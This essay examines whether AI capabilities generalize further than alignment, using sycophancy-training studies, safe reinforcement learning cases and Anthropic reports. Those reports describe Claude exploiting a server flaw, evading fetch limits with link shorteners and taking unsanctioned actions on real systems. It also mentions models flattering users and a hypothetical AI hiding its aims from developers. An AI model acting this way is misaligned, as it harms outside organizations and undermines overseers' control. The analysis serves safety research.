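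Both the skill and the habit of misconduct spread beyond the training topic, though the habit was weaker for capitals and medicine than for mathematics. Practice with divisors wouldn't be expected to teach a model capital cities, so the two can't be compared on topics that far from the training. The results also varied a lot between training runs. On this evidence, neither the skill nor the habit clearly generalized further.

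The result of trying to remove the flattery is more favorable to the claim. Azarbal and colleagues added training examples in which the assistant corrects a user who is wrong about a capital city. The model learned to correct these errors but kept flattering users about divisors, even though the flattery had earlier spread from mathematics to capitals. However, the corrective examples made up less than a quarter of the training data, so the model didn't get equal practice at flattery and correction.

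Giving the corrective examples enough weight to stop the flattery reduced the gains in mathematics. The best of the seven methods tested penalized changes to the model's answer probabilities on those examples. While it improved the model's behavior, it also reduced its skill somewhat.

In their other experiment, they trained a model to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep its conduct good on other subjects. They scored "task performance" by how often its medical advice was harmful, which confounds ability with alignment. The trade-off they found is between bad conduct in one area and good conduct elsewhere, so it provides little evidence about skill.

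### Four incidents in how many chances?

Behavior in real use is less artificial than behavior in tests, but it is much harder to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude, the company's AI model, took on real websites and servers. In three, Claude got past a barrier instead of stopping. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In the fourth, it submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have. Anthropic says these actions had minimal effects.

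Claude's workarounds in Anthropic's internal tests look competent but unsafe, since exploiting a server flaw takes skill. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they happened. A search for misconduct also leaves out the runs in which Claude met a barrier and stopped, and without those runs we can't tell whether Claude works around barriers habitually or only rarely.

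A large number of transcripts doesn't by itself give a meaningful failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. After a fourth came to light, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search gives a rate of one in 47,000 and the second a rate of one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because the second search included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had little or no opportunity to break into anything. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which Claude could have gained such access and had some reason to try.

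These four cases also involve both ability and alignment. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed what it was told, its mistake was partly a failure of ability, because it did not recognize that its internet access was real.

For one incident, the total number of runs is known. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 percent if the runs were independent. This rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because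 the runs were a hacking exercise with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. To test the claim, the institute would have to run the same exercise with and without internet access and report both how often the model retrieved the data and how often it broke the rules.

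## What agents with explicit costs can and cannot show about alignment

When a language model breaks a rule, it is hard to tell whether it misread the situation or was pursuing something else. Agents with explicit costs seem easier to study because researchers can record reward and cost separately at every step. If such an agent keeps its return but exceeds its cost budget under distribution shift, the argument goes, it has kept its skill but lost its restraint, and more capable AI systems could likewise keep their abilities but lose the values people tried to instill.

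In some experiments, agents keep their return while exceeding their cost budget. These violations are evidence about alignment only if they come from the agent's goals, rather than from an inability to predict or control the costs of its actions.

### Three ways into wet concrete

Suppose Car delivers tools on building sites, where the hazards are patches of wet concrete. In training, it spent at most 25 steps per episode in them. On a new site, it still makes its deliveries but spends 40 steps per episode in wet concrete. At least three things could have gone wrong:

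- Car mispredicts the danger. The new floor is slippery, so Car slides into patches that it would have missed in training.
- The cost function no longer tracks harm. It counts steps inside patches marked on a map, and builders have poured concrete in new places without updating the map. Car stays off the marked patches and drives through the real ones.
- Car pursues something other than the trained objective. On the training sites, orange cones always surrounded wet concrete, and Car learned to keep away from cones. Nobody has put cones around the concrete on the new site, so Car drives straight through it, yet makes neat detours around some cones in a dry corner.

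| What changed on the new site | Recorded cost | Steps in wet concrete | Would a correct forecast of its path keep Car out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Outdated map | 0 | 40 | No |
| Missing cones | 40 | 40 | No |

The recorded cost distinguishes a bad cost function from the other two causes. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified objective still scores well on that objective, while an agent that has misgeneralized its goal scores badly on the objective it was trained on. The last column shows whether the agent failed to predict what would happen, or predicted it but didn't take it into account.

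Only the case with the missing cones matches the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. There, Car steers as well as ever and the cost function still measures the right thing, but Car competently does something else. On the slippery floor, Car fails because it lacks the ability to do the task safely. The outdated map is also an alignment problem, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists both misspecified and misgeneralized goals as routes to misaligned AI and notes that they can occur together. But Car kept the recorded cost at zero in that case, so it isn't evidence that learned restraint generalizes badly.

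A cost function can also be wrong before any distribution shift. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found that a standard way of learning costs from preferences tends to miss rare, very high costs. The learned cost function therefore underestimates the average cost, and agents trained on it behave too aggressively.

### Mostly skids

Most violations in the safe reinforcement learning literature resemble the slippery floor. The race car that As and colleagues tested was subject to tire forces that its simulator lacked, Mankowitz and colleagues lengthened their walker's thighs, and the diabetes policies were applied to patients whose insulin sensitivity they couldn't observe. In each case, the same actions had new effects while the cost kept its meaning, and nothing obviously corresponded to the cones.

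The shield in the diabetes study gives some support to this reading. It takes the trained policy's most likely doses, forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each, and lowers the probability of those with dangerous forecasts. Time in range improved without retraining, so the policies often already gave a safer dose a high probability and needed a better forecast to select it. But Kwon, Lamp and Feng also built their own safety thresholds into the shield, and those would also have restrained a policy with the wrong goal.

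Underestimating danger causes agents to violate constraints even without a distribution shift. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this underestimation as a key factor in violations during training. Its method reduces violations by storing past unsafe states and adding cost near those states.

Still, these are only the most likely explanations, not measured ones, and the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Suppose Car learned to drive slowly near concrete, which was enough to keep it out of the concrete on a floor with good grip. On a slippery floor, it follows that rule perfectly and slides in anyway. We could say that it mispredicted the skid, or that it was pursuing slowness instead of clean wheels. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also notes that, in AI systems generally,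 misgeneralized goals are often hard to distinguish from misgeneralized capabilities.

A wrong goal doesn't always make an agent less safe. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid while monsters chased it. Shields protected it but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

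### What a cost budget leaves out

Even a violation with the right cause would be limited evidence, because constrained agents differ from the systems in dispute in several ways.

Designers of a constrained agent define the cost, measure it and train on it directly. Nobody can measure dishonesty or unkindness this way, so developers rely on ratings and examples, which can be wrong. Unless the failures have the same cause, the fact that agents break rules they train on directly doesn't show that they will break rules they learn indirectly. Better prediction would prevent most skids, and more capable systems usually predict better.

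The agents are also small. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a standard example of goal misgeneralization, a network with 3.5 million parameters. Such agents have no model of the people who train and test them. Shah and colleagues imagine two very knowledgeable AI systems, one that does its task as intended and another that wants something else but knows its developers may shut it down for bad behavior. The two would behave identically in training. A walking robot can't be the second kind of system, so its violations are not evidence of how common such systems would be.

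Finally, somebody has to choose the size of the budget. An agent with a binding budget of 25 uses all of it, and lowering the budget to 20 can reverse which limit it breaks first. People who value honesty don't lie up to a fixed limit. But some language model training involves a similar trade-off. When training InstructGPT, one of its early models, OpenAI told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness.

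### Too little practice

One weakness does carry over from robots to language models, because neither gets equal practice at everything. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when practice is too scarce to rule out the wrong goal. In one of its mazes, a mouse should reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner usually does just as well.

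Let α be the share of training mazes where the two goals call for different behavior, and suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The corner-seeking mouse falls short of the best possible return by at most 1 in each of those mazes and by nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, it can accept this mouse whenever α ≤ ε.

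Consistent with this, agents trained in the experiments on a fixed mix of mazes pursued the wrong goal unless the goals called for different behavior in at least about 10 percent of the mazes, or about 1 percent in one of the three environments. These agents did well in ordinary mazes and scored highly on the wrong goal in those where the goals differed, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the failure.

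The same arithmetic applies to costs. Suppose only 1 percent of Car's training episodes contain wet concrete, and a Car that ignores it spends 100 steps there, at a cost of 1 per step. Its average cost per episode is 1, below the budget of 25, so it passes training without learning to avoid wet concrete. On a site where 90 percent of episodes contain wet concrete, its average cost is 90. It may still make deliveries as well as before, because it practiced them in every training episode.

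Passing in training therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe to use, and here the average cost hides the reason. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that limits on the worst cases give a stronger signal of violation, but the result depends on how many cases one chooses to count. The problem would show up in the worst 1 percent of Car's training episodes, which have an average cost of 100, but not in the worst 5 percent, which average only 20.

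In this example, safety degrades more than skill because training covered it less, not because of anything inherent to safety. If Car had encountered concrete in every episode and a delivery in only 1 percent of them, its deliveries would degrade more than its safety.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduce the problem by training more often on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. In the cheese-and-corner maze, this produced the intended behavior when the two goals required different behavior in only 1 percent of the original mazes. But the method has to estimate the best achievable return, and in a harder environment with keys and chests, poor estimates made one version do worse than ordinary training.

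### Reading the danger estimate

Researchers could try to tell the causes apart by reading the agent's estimate of future cost just before it enters a hazard. If the estimate is high, the agent hasn't overlooked the danger. A low estimate is harder to interpret. Car's would be low on the slippery floor because it expects to miss the concrete, and low on the site without cones because it associates cost with cones. To distinguish these cases, researchers would also need to know where the agent expects to end up.

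Nobody seems to have run this full test on a constrained agent, but several experiments come close. Kenton and colleagues give an example from one new grid, where a separately trained classifier correctly rates a step into lava as unsafe but one of their nine agents would have taken it. The training experience evidently contained enough information to recognize the danger.

Ju and colleagues trained their safety critic on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. Its estimate of the robot's safety still dropped before failures. Under frequent pushes on uneven ground, an ordinary policy without the critic lost much of its success rate and return, so the safety estimate seems to have transferred better than the ability to walk. But the critic's task was easier, since it worked best when predicting only half a second ahead. Predicting a full second ahead tended to make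 it too cautious.

A separate estimator can't show what the policy itself relied on. Even an estimator trained alongside the policy may not match it, as happened with the critic in CoinRun, because the policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions after training.

Researchers can also examine a policy's internal components. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single attention head in π0.5, a large vision-language-action model, indicates which object the robot arm is about to approach. Attention heads are components that pick out relevant parts of the input. In one set of tasks with an obstacle near the target, the model completed 67.5 percent of episodes but hit something in 86.5 percent. The researchers then added a filter that used this head to identify the target and treated everything else as an obstacle. This reduced the share of episodes with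 a collision to 32.5 percent, while the completion rate fell only slightly, to 63 percent.

So the model had information that could help prevent collisions, but didn't use it to avoid them. This looks like the third cause, except that the head marks the target rather than the danger, and a separate tracker had to locate the obstacles. Park and colleagues also didn't train the model on a collision cost, so the constraint was missing from the start rather than learned and then lost under distribution shift.

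A more decisive test would give Car a sensor for the floor's grip. Researchers would run Car on a slippery floor within the range it trained on, supplying the true reading in some episodes and an outdated one in others. If the true reading brought the cost back within budget, misprediction was the cause. If Car still drove through concrete it could easily have avoided, as its own forecast predicted, misprediction would be a poor explanation.

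### Trading places

Another proposal is to use the same quantity once as the reward and once as the constraint. If safety is inherently fragile, it should fail first in both roles, but if constraints are fragile, whichever quantity is the constraint should fail first.

This test is less informative than it sounds, because the same driving can count as a safety failure or a task failure depending on which quantity is constrained. Suppose one Car maximizes return with a cost of at most 25, and a second minimizes cost with a return of at least 22. In the earlier example of careful and fast driving, both drive fast in half their episodes, for a return of 22 and a cost of 25. If a slippery floor lowers return by 8 percent and raises cost by 8 percent, both Cars get a return of about 20.2 and a cost of 27. The first has then broken its safety limit, and the second has failed its task requirement.

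More generally, if no policy can improve one of these two figures without worsening the other, the two problems have the same best policies. Any consistent difference after a swap must then come from how training finds a policy. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) suggests that one cause may be that, as in planners, errors in the size of cost estimates matter more than errors in the size of reward estimates.

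Swapping the roles of reward and constraint is practical. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) used constraints in place of a reward function to teach a robot with six wheels on telescopic legs to stand up. But no published experiment appears to have trained two matched agents, with the roles reversed in one of them, and compared them under distribution shift.

The closest example is a thought experiment in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). An expert always takes a path worth 9 instead of a shorter path worth 10 that crosses a certain spot. A learner could conclude that the spot is forbidden, or that crossing it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. Either rule reproduces the expert's choice, because the penalty makes the shorter path worth 8.5. In a new environment, the longer path is worth only 8. A learner that inferred the penalty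 would now cross the spot, while one that inferred the constraint would still avoid it.

Here the constraint generalizes better, as Ray and colleagues conjectured. However, both learners replan for the new environment, unlike a fixed policy. Confusing reward with constraint can also cause failures in the other direction. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward inferred from a constrained expert may fail once the constraint no longer applies, if the inference ignored the constraint.

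### Equal practice and larger models

In a fair comparison, decisions that affect cost would also come up in training as often as decisions that affect reward, and both limits would leave the same margin, such as 20 percent. Researchers should also score the agent on wrong goals it is likely to have learned, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. For example, they could count Car's detours around harmless cones.

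In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on 19,664 demonstrations that all avoided collisions. Every example taught both the task and safety, so the training data came fairly close to covering the two equally, though by accident. More varied training produced safer movements, while task success remained the bottleneck. If safety were inherently fragile, we would expect the opposite, but the study didn't equalize the difficulty or the limits of completing the task and staying safe.

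Repeating such tests with larger models would help to separate the causes. If violations come from misprediction, they should become rarer as models predict better. If they come from wrong goals, they could persist or become more effective as skill improves. No published study appears to have done this with constrained agents of increasing size, and the nearest evidence is mixed:

- In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, stronger robot models tended to have fewer unsafe successes. The unsafe share of successful episodes was three times as high for a model called ACT as for OpenVLA-oft. But these models differ in much more than size.
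- *STEVE-1* (2023), which describes an agent for the game Minecraft, reports less misgeneralization with more training data. When told to look up and punch a tree, a version with less data punched the air, while one with more data first walked to a tree. This could as easily be a gain in ability as a better grasp of the goal.
- *Generalization Analogies* (2023) found that larger reward models didn't consistently generalize better. They improved only under extreme shifts.

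### Simple enough, or too simple

Researchers who study small agents can answer that simplicity lets them know exactly what the agent trained on, count every harm and change one thing at a time. Nobody could vary α so precisely for a language model, because nobody can list all the wrong goals that fit its training data.

Critics reply that simple systems leave out the mechanism in dispute, such as an AI system understanding its training well enough to hide its aims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* adds that demonstrations like CoinRun, whose training and test data differ greatly, aren't evidence about more realistic settings. It also suggests that developers are unlikely to deploy a system if its goals and abilities misgeneralize together. But it accepts that a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal may be misaligned in practice, regardless of its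 internal workings.

An agent in a small maze is enough to test the worry that training leaves the goal ambiguous, because that worry doesn't depend on self-awareness or deception. But the critics are right that an agent with a fixed policy can't test the argument that skills correct themselves while values don't, since it corrects neither. That test would take agents that keep learning in use, start with one wrong belief and one wrong preference, and have the same opportunity to discover both.
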